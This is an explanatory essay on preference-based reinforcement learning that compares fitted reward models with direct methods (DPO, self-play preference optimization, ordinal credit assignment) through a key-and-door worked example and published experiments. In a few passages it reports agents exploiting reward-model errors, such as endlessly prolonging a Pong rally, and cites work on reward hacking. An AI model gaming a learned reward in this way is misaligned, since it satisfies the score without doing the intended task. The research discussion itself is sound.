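# Reward models learned from pairwise preferences: when they help credit assignment and when they do not

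## The problem of assigning credit from pairwise comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, to maximize the total reward. Someone has to specify the reward first, and for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. It replaces the written reward with comparisons in which a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. About an hour of these judgments was enough to teach an agent a backflip.

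A comparison is easy to give but carries very little information. It is a single judgement of two stretches of behaviour, each made of many actions, with no reasons given. Training still has to raise the probability of some actions and lower that of others. Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to an outcome that was judged as a whole. One approach fits a reward model to the comparisons, usually a neural network that scores every step, and then trains the policy on the scores. Another, the direct approach, updates the policy from the comparisons without a reward model.

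### A key, an apple and a door

Key-to-Door is a standard test of credit assignment. In the version that *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes, the agent can pick up a key in the first room for no immediate reward, then collect apples in the second room for a reward each. It can open a door in the last room only if it has the key. *Look Back* (2026) tests agents on a linear variant of the task.

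Shrink it to three decisions. In room one the agent takes the key or leaves it, and the reward is 0 either way. In room two it takes an apple for a reward of 1, or walks past. In room three it tries the door, which gives 5 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. One full run through the rooms, with its states and actions, is a trajectory, and any stretch of it is a segment. The return is the sum of rewards over the trajectory, so a run with key, apple and open door has a return of 6. The same sum counted from a later step onward is the reward-to-go, which in room three of that run is 5. (Many tasks also discount, which means that they multiply later rewards by a factor below one. Three rooms are too few to bother.)

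Now suppose that the current policy takes the key with probability 0.5, independently takes the apple with probability 0.5, and always tries the door. The value of a state is the expected reward-to-go from there, which at the start is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3. The advantage of an action is the expected reward-to-go after choosing it minus the value of the state. An agent that takes the key can expect 5.5, so the advantage of taking it is 5.5 − 3 = 2.5.

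| Action | Reward at that step | Advantage under the coin-tossing policy |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key | 0 | +2.5 |
| Take the apple | 1 | +0.5 |
| Open the door with the key | 5 | 0 |

The two columns run in opposite orders. The door gives the largest reward, but the policy always tries it, so that decision needs no improvement. The key gives no reward, but the decision about it most needs to change.

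### From comparisons to a reward model

To fit a reward model one needs an assumption about how rewards turn into judgments. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. Christiano and colleagues applied it to segments. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two segments and $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model predicts at step $t$. The probability that the judge prefers the first segment is then

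$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

This is the logistic function of the difference between the two sums. With the true rewards of the example, a run with the key and the apple (return 6) beats a run with the key alone (return 5) about 73 percent of the time, and a run with the key alone beats one with the apple alone (return 1) about 98 percent of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

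Fitting the model means choosing $\hat r$ to make the recorded judgments as probable as possible, or, what comes to the same thing, minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu)} \left[\, \mu_1 \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1) \,\right]$$

where $\mu$ records the label: (1, 0) if the judge chose the first segment, (0, 1) if the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. A model that gave the winner a 73 percent chance pays a loss of 0.31 on that comparison. One that gave it 27 percent pays 1.31.

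The loss depends only on the sum of the predicted rewards in each segment, so a single label pushes up the predicted reward of every step in the winning segment by the same amount and pushes down every step in the losing one. The model learns to distinguish steps from the pattern across many comparisons. For example, if two runs both include the key and the door, but only the winning run includes the apple, the rewards for the key and the door cancel and the label bears only on the apple. A neural network also helps because it gives similar scores to similar steps, so what it learns about one apple can carry over to the next.

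The formula also assumes that people judge a segment by the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. Take two clips that end at the exit of room one, one with the key in hand and one without. Both sums are zero, so the formula predicts that each clip is equally likely to be chosen, while most people who know about the door would pick the clip with the key. Knox and colleagues propose that preferences follow regret, the amount by which a segment's actions fall short of the best available ones. Leaving the key lowers the best possible return from 6 to 1, a regret of 5, and their model predicts that the judge would choose the clip with the key 99 percent of the time. When they collected human judgments on a grid-world delivery task, regret predicted the choices better than summed reward did. The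 objection does not apply to experiments with a simulated judge that adds up the rewards, but it limits how far the results of such experiments apply to people.

### Two jobs under one name

"Credit assignment" covers two different jobs here, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The first is to split a judgment on a whole segment into rewards for its steps. In the example, this means working out from comparisons of runs that the door is worth 5, the apple 1 and the key 0. *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the key challenge of learning rewards from preferences. Longer segments make it harder because more steps share each judgment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accepts this difficulty when it compares full trajectories instead of short clips. Taranovic,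 Celik and colleagues (2026) stress in *PAWS* that the split need not be unique, since different step rewards can add up to the same segment totals.

The second job is to turn step rewards into the long-run value of an action. This is the older problem, and it arises even when the reward is fully known. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Marvin Minsky in 1961. The usual tool is a critic, a learned estimate of value. The value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus the value of the state that follows, so the critic can work backwards. It first learns that standing at the door with the key is worth 5, then that walking through room two with the key is worth at least as much, and finally that picking up the key leads there.

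A perfect reward model would do all of the first job and none of the second. It would give the key a score of 0, its true reward. Christiano and colleagues note that once the model has scored the steps, an ordinary reinforcement learning problem remains. That problem can still be hard. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) reports on a standard agent that received the true rewards of a larger Key-to-Door task, with 5 for the door. The agent easily learned to pick up the apples but failed to learn to take the key consistently. It already had the true rewards, so no reward model could have given it more accurate ones.

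In practice, the reward model and the critic don't divide the work strictly. An error in the learned reward can help. If the reward model gives picking up the key some of the credit for opening the door, the agent gets a signal earlier and the critic has less credit left to assign. Christiano and colleagues allow for this when they remark that human feedback might provide a "better-shaped" reward than the task's own.

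Direct methods do not finish the first job before starting the second. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for instance, adjusts the policy's own probabilities until they account for the comparisons. Such a method can learn about the key only from verdicts on behaviour that included it.

### What it means for preferences to follow a true reward

A reward model should work best when the preferences come from a true reward. Experimenters create this condition by taking a task with a known reward, hiding the reward from the agent, and having a program use it to judge the comparisons. But "the preferences follow a true reward" can mean two things.

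Saying that a reward function generates preferences can mean that the judge always picks the segment with the higher sum. Christiano and colleagues define "generated by" this way, and their synthetic judge follows this rule. It can also mean that the judge picks at random with the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often errs when the sums are close and almost never when they are far apart. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of simulated judges, connects the two meanings with a constant $\beta$ that multiplies the difference in returns. When the returns differ by 4, as they do between the run with only the key and the run with only the apple, the judge picks the better run 98 percent of the time at $\beta = 1$, about 60 percent at $\beta = 0.1$, and half the time at $\beta = 0$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the error rate approaches zero. The benchmark represents plain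 mistakes with a separate judge that gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, however large the difference.

Error-free preference labels can be less useful than noisy ones for recovering a reward. Knox and colleagues prove this with a choice between a safe action, which gives 0, and a gamble, which gives either a prize or a loss of 10 with equal chance. An error-free judge of outcomes ranks the prize above safety and safety above the loss whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble's average reward is below 0 if the prize is 9 and above 0 if it is 11, so no number of such labels can determine which action is best. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) also concludes that the optimal policy can be impossible to identify with an error-free judge. Bradley-Terry noise removes this particular obstacle because how often the judge errs depends on how far apart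 the rewards are.

That result assumes unlimited data, so it should be applied with caution. Whether the prize is worth 9 or 11, a Bradley-Terry judge prefers it to safety more than 99.98 percent of the time, and telling the two values apart would take an enormous number of labels. The noise is informative mainly when the differences in reward are small. When chance plays no part, as in the three rooms, the agent needs only the ranking of full trajectories, because the best one ranks first whatever the exact rewards.

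The two senses also call for different fitting procedures. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) minimise the cross-entropy loss for Bradley-Terry labels and use a linear program for error-free labels. The linear program searches for any reward weights that reproduce every recorded preference.

### Labels and environment steps

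"Sample efficiency" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that a method needs few comparisons or that the agent needs few steps in its environment. Wang and colleagues call the number of comparisons query complexity and the number of environment steps sample complexity, and they explain how reducing one can increase the other. Asking the judge about every trajectory adds no environment steps, but the number of labels then grows in proportion to the agent's experience, and training has to stop and wait for answers. Learning the whole reward before training starts avoids the waiting but requires a varied collection of trajectories. Without a good existing dataset, gathering those trajectories can be as hard as the original learning problem.

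The two approaches need very different numbers of comparisons. Christiano and colleagues asked for labels on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, and their contractors took three to five seconds per comparison. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses a direct method that compares each new trajectory with a queue of typically 10 to 100 recent ones. Even with a queue of 10, judging 1,000 trajectories takes 10,000 comparisons, which would be eight to fourteen hours of work at the contractors' pace but would take a program acting as judge very little time.

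A reward model can ease the trade-off because it can score behaviour that no judge has seen. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) rescores all of the agent's past experience each time the reward model changes, so old environment steps stay useful and each label affects the rewards of more of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues learn a reward from comparisons of imagined trajectories, which requires labels but no environment steps. A claim that one approach is more efficient therefore means little unless we know which quantity was held fixed and how expensive the judge was.

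Researchers disagree about whether a reward model helps when a true reward produced the labels. Those who favour reward models expect them to identify which steps led to the preference and to generalise to new behaviour, so that the agent learns from fewer samples. Those who favour direct methods reply that the comparisons already contain whatever a reward model could learn from them, and that when labels are easy to collect, one may as well train on them directly.

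## The case for fitting a reward model

The case for a reward model assumes that a trajectory's score is the sum of the scores of its steps. If that holds, a judgment on one trajectory is also evidence about every other trajectory that shares a step with it. Swamy and colleagues, who propose a direct method instead, still see the appeal. They call labels from a true reward the most favourable setting for a reward model, because one might hope that its ability to generalise would allow "careful credit assignment for sample efficient learning".

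### Twenty numbers instead of ten trillion

Suppose a task has 20 state-action pairs and each trajectory lasts ten steps. There are up to $20^{10}$ trajectories, about ten trillion (fewer if the environment rules out some sequences). If each trajectory had its own unrelated score, we would learn nothing about the rest by comparing two of them. With an additive reward, each trajectory's score is the sum of the rewards for its state-action pairs, so 20 numbers determine every score.

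Write $r_j$ for the reward of pair $j$ and $n_j(\tau)$ for the number of times trajectory $\tau$ visits it. The Bradley-Terry model then becomes

$$\log \frac{P(\tau^1 \succ \tau^2)}{P(\tau^2 \succ \tau^1)} = \sum_{j=1}^{20} \left[ n_j(\tau^1) - n_j(\tau^2) \right] r_j$$

This is an ordinary logistic regression with 20 unknown coefficients, but comparisons can determine only 19 of them. Every trajectory has ten steps, so adding 1 to all the rewards raises every return by 10 and changes no comparison. Christiano and colleagues fix this arbitrary constant by shifting the predicted rewards so that they average zero.

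Suppose the labels show that pair 7 is worth more than pair 12. The model can then rank any two trajectories that differ only in that one has pair 7 where the other has pair 12. There are up to five trillion such comparisons, and the judge need not have seen any of them.

Real tasks have far more than 20 state-action pairs, so a neural network replaces the list of numbers, and similar steps share its parameters. The network can be small. Christiano and colleagues used two layers of 64 units for their simulated robots. The true rewards in those tasks were also simple, at most quadratic in the features of the robot's state.

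The counting argument compares an additive reward with no structure, but every direct method uses some structure. A policy also shares parameters, and in a task with 20 state-action pairs it consists of at most 20 probabilities. So an advocate of reward models must also argue that rewards are easier to learn from the labels than a policy is, or that they are more useful once learned.

### What one label teaches

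A single label gives very little of this structure. Start with all 20 rewards at zero, so that the model gives either trajectory an even chance, and take one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss. With learning rate $\eta$, the update for each pair is

$$r_j \leftarrow r_j + \eta \, (1 - P) \left[ n_j(\text{winner}) - n_j(\text{loser}) \right]$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual winner. Suppose that only pair 7 has a true reward, of 1, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The winner visits pairs 1 to 10 once each, and the loser visits pairs 1 to 6 and 11 to 14. The six shared pairs cancel. With $\eta = 0.2$ and $P = 0.5$, pairs 7 to 10 each rise by 0.1 and pairs 11 to 14 each fall by 0.1. The model now gives the winner a 69 percent chance, which is an improvement, but pairs 8, 9 and 10 have received exactly as much credit as pair 7.

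Repeating this comparison a thousand times would push the two groups further apart but never separate 7 from 8. A second comparison can separate them. Its winner contains the six shared pairs plus 7, 11, 12 and 13, and its loser contains the same six plus 8, 9, 10 and 14. The model gives the winner only a 40 percent chance, so the correction is a little larger than before. In a third comparison, 7, 8, 11 and 14 beat 9, 10, 12 and 13, again with the same six pairs on both sides.

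| State-action pair | True reward | After one label | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | +0.10 | +0.22 | +0.32 |
| 8 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | +0.10 | −0.02 | −0.12 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.02 | +0.12 |
| 12 and 13 | 0 | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.08 |
| 14 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.22 | −0.12 |

Three labels are enough to put pair 7 well ahead. After the first two, pair 14's estimated reward was as low as pair 7's was high, only because pair 14 had been on the losing side both times. The third label began to correct this. The reward model can therefore assign credit only if the comparisons include the steps in different combinations.

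*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) points out that an untrained agent exploring at random may reach few states, so its clips look alike and the judge can't convey much by choosing between them. The paper's remedy is to start the agent from expert demonstrations. Christiano and colleagues tried to choose informative pairs instead. They trained three reward models on different samples of the labels, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and asked the judge about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this method did worse than choosing pairs at random.

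### What a fitted model is good for

Judges see very little of the behaviour that a reward model scores. In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips covered at most 275,000 steps, but the model supplied the reward for all 50 million steps of training. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people give feedback while the agent is running, and a reward model fitted to that feedback continues to guide training after they stop.

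The reward model can also rescore old experience, as Lee and colleagues do in PEBBLE. Many agents keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps and their rewards, and learn from each step repeatedly. Recomputing a stored reward takes a pass through a network and no new labels. Swamy and colleagues did this for the reward models they compared with their own method, and found that it worked better than keeping the original scores. A method that scores a trajectory by its win rate against recent behaviour would have to query the judge again to update an old score.

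Advocates also expect a reward model to cope better with mistaken labels. The model is fitted to all the labels together, so a few wrong ones are outweighed by the right ones that bear on the same pair. If the agent instead uses each label directly as its reward, an error goes straight into the update. Swamy and colleagues accept this argument and expected their own method to be less robust because it lacks the "averaging effect" of a model. Experiments are needed to show how large the effect is in practice.

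Averaging has its own weakness, because one badly wrong label can greatly distort the fit under the plain Bradley-Terry loss. When the judge picks the clip the model rates lower, the loss grows without limit as the predicted difference grows. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the judge answers at random 10 percent of the time. The model then gives every answer a probability of at least 5 percent, which caps the loss from a single label at about 3.

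Finally, a reward model makes the feedback denser. A judge who compares two 25-step clips provides at most one bit, while the model assigns a reward to each of the 50 steps. The extra detail comes from the other labels and from the assumption that a clip's value is the sum of its step rewards, so it is only as good as they are. If it is good, the agent gets feedback on a mistake within a step or two.

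### The founding experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the approach on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They kept updating the reward model as new comparisons came in, either from people or from their error-free program. For reference, they also trained agents on the true reward. Many of these tasks normally end early when the robot falls or the player dies. Because this reveals part of the goal, they replaced the early endings with penalties that the agent had to learn about.

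In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", training with 700 labels from a program nearly matched training on the true reward in all eight robot tasks, though the runs were less stable. With 1,400 labels, the agent did slightly better than with the true reward. The paper suggests this may be because the learned reward was better shaped, since the procedure "assigns positive rewards to all behaviors that are typically followed by high reward".

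The worked example shows how that could happen. Suppose pair 8 nearly always comes just before pair 7. Few comparisons will then separate the two, so pair 8 will keep some of the credit and give the agent an earlier signal. The clips lasted only 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps, so credit could spread backwards only a short distance. This would do little to credit the agent for picking up a key that opens a door several minutes later. Christiano and colleagues qualified their explanation with "perhaps" and did not test it.

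In two other cases, the learned reward did better because the human labels contained information that the true reward lacked. On the Ant task, where a four-legged robot has to walk, training on human labels worked better than training on the program's labels, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. In the driving game Enduro, an agent that explores at random rarely passes another car, so it learned little even from the true reward. People tended to favour any progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their labels outperformed the same algorithm trained on the true reward. These results are evidence for the value of human judges, but a direct method could in principle have used the same labels.

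The Atari results were more mixed. On BeamRider and Pong, an agent trained with 3,300 labels from the program matched or nearly matched one trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert it got close but learned more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout it never matched it. With 5,500 human labels, the results were usually similar to or slightly worse than those from the program's labels, and on Qbert the agent failed to clear the first level.

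In one variation, they cut the clips on the robot tasks to a single step, so each label compared two actions in two states and there was no credit to divide among steps. Performance fell with the same 700 labels, and they estimated that matching the results from longer clips would take significantly more comparisons. This suggests that dividing credit was not the main difficulty. A longer clip makes it less clear which steps led to the preference, but it gives the model information about more steps, and at these lengths the benefit outweighed the loss.

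Another experiment by Christiano and colleagues counts against the standard two-stage procedure, which collects all the labels before training the agent. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent moved on to behaviour that was missing from the reward model's training data and exploited the model's errors. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. The reward model is therefore most useful for scoring unlabelled behaviour that is similar to what the judge has labelled.

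Lee and colleagues designed PEBBLE (2021) to learn more from each preference label. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method had used learning algorithms that discard experience soon after using it. PEBBLE instead used one with a replay buffer, so it could relabel the rewards of old steps. The agent also explored without any reward before the first preference query, to make the first clips more varied. A scripted teacher chose between clips according to the true reward. On simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE received 400, 700 or 1,400 labels, while Preference PPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, received 1,400 or 2,100. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward, while Preference PPO fell short of its own true-reward counterpart. The two systems differ in several ways, so this result alone can't show which change mattered, but in a separate test PEBBLE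 performed clearly worse without relabelling.

### The comparison they left out

Neither set of experiments included a method that trains the agent directly on preference labels. Christiano and colleagues compared their reward model with training on the true reward, and Lee and colleagues did the same but also compared theirs with another reward-model method. The results show that a reward model can recover most of the value of a hidden reward from about a thousand labels, but not whether an agent trained directly on them would have needed more or fewer.

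In 2017, Christiano and colleagues rejected using human feedback directly because their agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which was too much to pay people to judge. They estimated that the reward model reduced the necessary human interaction by a factor of about 1,000. An Atari run then cost around $25 in computing and $36 in labels at the US minimum wage, so further savings on labels would have made little difference. This argument for a reward model depends on judges being expensive, so it is much weaker when the judge is a program.

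*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* includes a comparison closer to the missing one. On eight simulated manipulation tasks with a fixed dataset, it tests a plain reward model against inverse preference learning, which learns from the preferences without fitting a separate reward model. With 100 labels, the reward model had the higher success rate on seven of the eight tasks and averaged 45 percent against 24. With 200 labels, it was ahead on only four, though its average was still higher, at 42 percent against 29. Results often varied by more than ten percentage points between runs, so the small differences mean little.

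That supports using reward models when labels are scarce, but it doesn't show that better credit assignment was the cause. Doubling the labels did not improve the reward model's average. On the box-closing task, where it succeeded about 2 percent of the time, its predicted rewards barely varied within a segment.

### The argument in robotics today

Researchers now make this case most often in robotics, because a robot that learns only from success or failure gets very little feedback. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) presents preferences as a way to get denser rewards with less work for the human supervisor. In the paper's own method, people compare trajectories on several qualities, such as speed and care, but the paper also tests a reward model fitted to a single overall preference. On a simulated task of putting two objects into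 the right containers in the right order, policies trained with that model succeeded 73 to 79 percent of the time, while two baselines that learned from success labels succeeded 9 and 17 percent of the time.

Step-by-step credit can't explain this large gap, because Torne and colleagues add up the predicted rewards and train the policy to produce behaviour that matches a given total, so the policy never sees the rewards of single steps. The experiment does show that comparisons can distinguish between failures that a success label lumps together. The rule for training the policy from the scores also mattered a great deal. A baseline that used their richer, many-quality reward model with a different training rule reached only 18 percent. In their plot of one attempt at setting a table, the single-preference reward had a large spike near the end, where the robot had completed nothing important.

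In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that dense rewards help. They trained a general reward model for robots on more than a million trajectories. For successful demonstrations, the target for each frame was the fraction of the demonstration completed so far. Failed attempts have no such target, since progress can rise and fall, but it is easy to say that a failure is worse than a success. Comparisons therefore let them use failed attempts that they would otherwise have thrown away. They measured how well the final scores ranked failed, partial and successful attempts on a scale from −1 to 1. On unfamiliar simulated tasks, training on progress alone gave 0.63, adding comparisons gave 0.74, and adding failed attempts to the comparisons gave 0.92.

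The better rankings carried over to learning. On two simulated tasks that an agent could master from success and failure alone, an agent trained with the full reward model needed only between a quarter and a half of the experience. In a separate test on fixed data from a real robot, Liang and colleagues found that their dense reward worked best with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest they tried. At 0.9, a reward 20 steps away counts for 12 percent of its value, compared with 82 percent at 0.99. The agent could discount later rewards this heavily because useful rewards arrived early, which is the help with credit assignment that advocates promise. But the rewards for single frames came from the part of the model trained on progress targets. The comparisons only helped to shape the underlying network, so preferences alone might not have produced those rewards.

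A wider test suggests that accurate scores during an attempt are hard to produce by any method. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose between them or filter data. But the scores given during an attempt tracked how much of it had elapsed more closely than the actual state of the task. A policy trained on such scores can be rewarded for moving without making progress on the task.

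## The case for using the comparisons directly

Everything a reward model encodes about a task comes from the comparisons or from assumptions its designers built in. If the labels do not distinguish two behaviours, the model can do so only by relying on those assumptions. Advocates of direct methods conclude that a reward model is an unnecessary step, which can lose or distort the information in the labels but cannot add to it.

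Learning a reward model first also introduces new errors. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, point out that a typical system trains up to four networks: a reward model, one or two critics and the policy. Wherever the reward model is wrong, the critic learns values for the wrong reward, and the policy learns from those values. The reward model also has its own settings, such as its size and when to stop training it, and choosing them well usually means holding back some labels for validation.

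The argument about information is correct but settles less than it seems to, because the labels don't contain the assumption that a trajectory's score is the sum of its step scores. When that assumption is true, it is very useful, as when it let 20 numbers replace ten trillion. A direct method that drops the assumption still has to assign credit to the right actions, either by averaging over many runs or by relying on a critic or the judge, depending on the method.

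### Win rates over whole trajectories

Self-play preference optimization (SPO), the method of Swamy and colleagues, leaves most of the work to averaging and a critic. Each comparison of a new trajectory $\xi$ with one from the queue $\mathcal{Q}$ of recent runs gives $\mathcal{P} = +1$ for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The average is the trajectory's win rate, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. SPO then divides it equally over the $H$ steps:

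$$r(\xi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|} \sum_{\xi' \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathcal{P}(\xi, \xi'), \qquad \tilde r(s_h, a_h) = \frac{r(\xi)}{H}$$

An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, with its usual critic, updates the policy on these rewards. The new trajectory replaces the oldest one in the queue.

Equal division looks like giving up on credit assignment. In the three-room example, a run that takes the key and the apple and opens the door earns the same reward for all three. But the agent learns from many runs. Under the coin-tossing policy there are four kinds, all equally likely:

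| Run | Return | Score against the current policy | Share per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key and apple | 6 | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Key only | 5 | +0.25 | +0.08 |
| Apple only | 1 | −0.25 | −0.08 |
| Neither | 0 | −0.75 | −0.25 |

The two runs with the key average +0.5 and the two without it average −0.5, so taking the key has an advantage of +0.5. Reinforcement learning algorithms normally credit an action only with the rewards from that step onward, so the apple gets two of the three shares, which gives it an advantage of about +0.17. The door has an advantage of 0 because every run tries it. These advantages rank the three actions in the same order as the true advantages of 2.5, 0.5 and 0, without anyone having to estimate what any single step was worth.

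Swamy and colleagues prove that equal division never changes which policies are optimal. The $H$ shares of $r(\xi)/H$ add up to $r(\xi)$, so every policy's expected total stays the same. This doesn't show how quickly an agent will learn an optimal policy, and equal division has two drawbacks during learning. Late decisions receive little credit, since in a run of 1,000 steps the last action gets only a thousandth of the score. The shares also depend on the whole run instead of the current state and action. An agent that opens the door with the key receives 0.25 if it took the apple earlier and 0.08 if it didn't, although the apple no longer matters. A critic given only the current state may have to treat that difference as noise. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but report that dividing the score made learning considerably faster in practice.

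SPO's reward also changes as the policy improves. Once every recent run takes both the key and the apple, the best possible run scores 0, because it only ties with the others. The underlying theory treats learning as a game between two policies, each trying to produce behaviour that the judge prefers to the other's. The solution is the minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Training two policies against each other tends to be unstable, but a single policy playing against itself is enough, because the game is symmetric and two players who start out identical would always make identical updates.

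When one policy clearly beats the rest, SPO also has a fast convergence guarantee. Suppose the best policy beats every other by a margin of at least $\Delta$ on the scale from −1 to 1, and no margin between two of the others exceeds $\Delta$. After $T$ rounds, the average of the policies played so far is a minimax winner up to an error of

$$\frac{1 + 2\,|\Pi| \ln T}{\Delta\, T}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies available. The usual guarantee for such games shrinks with $\sqrt{T}$, so cutting the error tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds. Here it takes a little over ten times as many. The improvement comes from the gap: the weight on worse policies shrinks exponentially as the rounds go by. An error-free judge comparing policies that each produce one fixed return, all different, gives $\Delta = 1$, the best case. This is Swamy and colleagues' answer to the worry that a method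 built for general preferences must be wasteful when a simple reward produced them.

The guarantee is weaker in practice than it looks. The error grows in proportion to the number of policies, which is enormous for a neural network. The guarantee also assumes that the learner sees exact win rates in each round, so $T$ is not the number of labels.

### Comparing what follows each step

SPO judges whole runs, so the score for a late action includes everything that happened before it. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, removes this by asking the judge a narrower question: from this moment on, which run did better? A group of $K$ trajectories starts from the same state and then goes its separate ways. At time $t$, the judge compares the trajectories that are still running, a set $A_t$. The label $c_t^{ij}$ is +1 if trajectory $i$ did better than trajectory $j$ from then on, −1 if it did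 worse and 0 for a tie. The advantage of the action that trajectory $i$ took at time $t$ is its average label:

$$\hat A_t^i = \frac{1}{|A_t| - 1} \sum_{j \in A_t,\, j \neq i} c_t^{ij}$$

An apple taken in room two now has no effect on the credit for the door in room three. But the runs being compared may be in different situations by then, which creates a new source of noise. In room two, one agent may hold the key and walk past the apple, while another has no key and takes it. The first goes on to earn 5 and the second only 1. The judge correctly prefers the first run, so the method credits walking past the apple. If the four kinds of run are equally common, walking past the apple with the key scores +0.25 and taking it without the key scores −0.25, even though taking the apple is the better action.

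Yu corrects for this with a critic $V_\phi$ that learns to rank states from the same labels, using the Bradley-Terry loss. The critic predicts each comparison from the two states alone, and the method subtracts the prediction:

$$\tilde A_t^i = \frac{1}{|A_t| - 1} \sum_{j \in A_t,\, j \neq i} \left[ c_t^{ij} - \left( 2\sigma\!\left(V_\phi(s_t^i) - V_\phi(s_t^j)\right) - 1 \right) \right]$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so the subtracted term ranges from −1 to 1, like the labels. In the example, a well-trained critic predicts that an agent with the key will beat one without it and tie with another that has it, so the expected score is +0.5 with the key and −0.5 without it. After the subtraction, taking the apple scores +0.25 and leaving it scores −0.25, whether or not the agent has the key.

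This critic and a reward model are both networks fitted to comparisons, but a bad reward model can push the policy in the wrong direction, while a bad critic makes learning noisier. The critic's prediction depends on the states and not on the action the agent has just chosen, so Yu proves that subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged, however bad the critic is. The proof requires computing the advantages before the critic trains on the current batch of labels, since otherwise the prediction would indirectly depend on the chosen actions. When Yu let a learned model of actions supply the whole advantage, the policy came to exploit the model's errors.

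The main theorem describes what the update without a critic optimizes, and by the argument above the critic does not change it. Policy-gradient methods raise the log-probability of each action in proportion to the reward-to-go $G_t$ that followed it. With comparisons, the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}[g] = K \sum_t c_t \Pr(T > t)\; \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; u_t(G_t) \;\middle|\; T > t \right]$$

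where $T$ is the length of the run, so that $\Pr(T > t)$ is the chance that it is still going at time $t$. The function $u_t(x)$ is the win rate of a reward-to-go of $x$ against other runs still going at time $t$, on the scale from −1 to 1. The factor $c_t$ is the chance that there is at least one such run to compare with. With groups of eight and a 10 percent chance that a run lasts until time $t$, that factor is about 0.52, so rarely reached steps count for less. Otherwise the formula is an ordinary policy gradient with the reward-to-go replaced by its win rate.

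A better outcome never gets a lower win rate, so much of the usual theory still applies. In deterministic environments, Yu proves that the optimal policy is stable, meaning that if some probability shifts to a worse action, the update reduces it again. A deterministic policy is unstable in the same sense if changing a single action would improve it. If the policy acts predictably after the current step, the update also ranks actions by their true values. If the later choices are random, the ranking can be wrong, though in Yu's numerical check on 300 small random tasks, only 2.1 percent of action pairs were ranked in the wrong order.

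The method also tolerates Bradley-Terry noise, because the errors fall mostly on near-ties, so clear differences keep almost their full weight. By contrast, a judge who flips a quarter of all answers at random, including clear cases, halves the signal.

The method needs a simulator that can restart from the same state. It also needs a judge who will answer many questions, because eight running trajectories give 28 pairs to compare at every time point.

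### A gamble that usually wins

Replacing rewards with win rates discards the size of a difference, and sometimes the size decides which action is best. In Yu's example, a safe option always gives a reward of 0, while a gamble gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. The gamble's average reward is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1, so an agent that maximizes expected reward should refuse it. But the gamble beats the safe option in 90 percent of comparisons and loses in 10 percent, for a score of 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8, so training on win rates teaches the agent to gamble every time.

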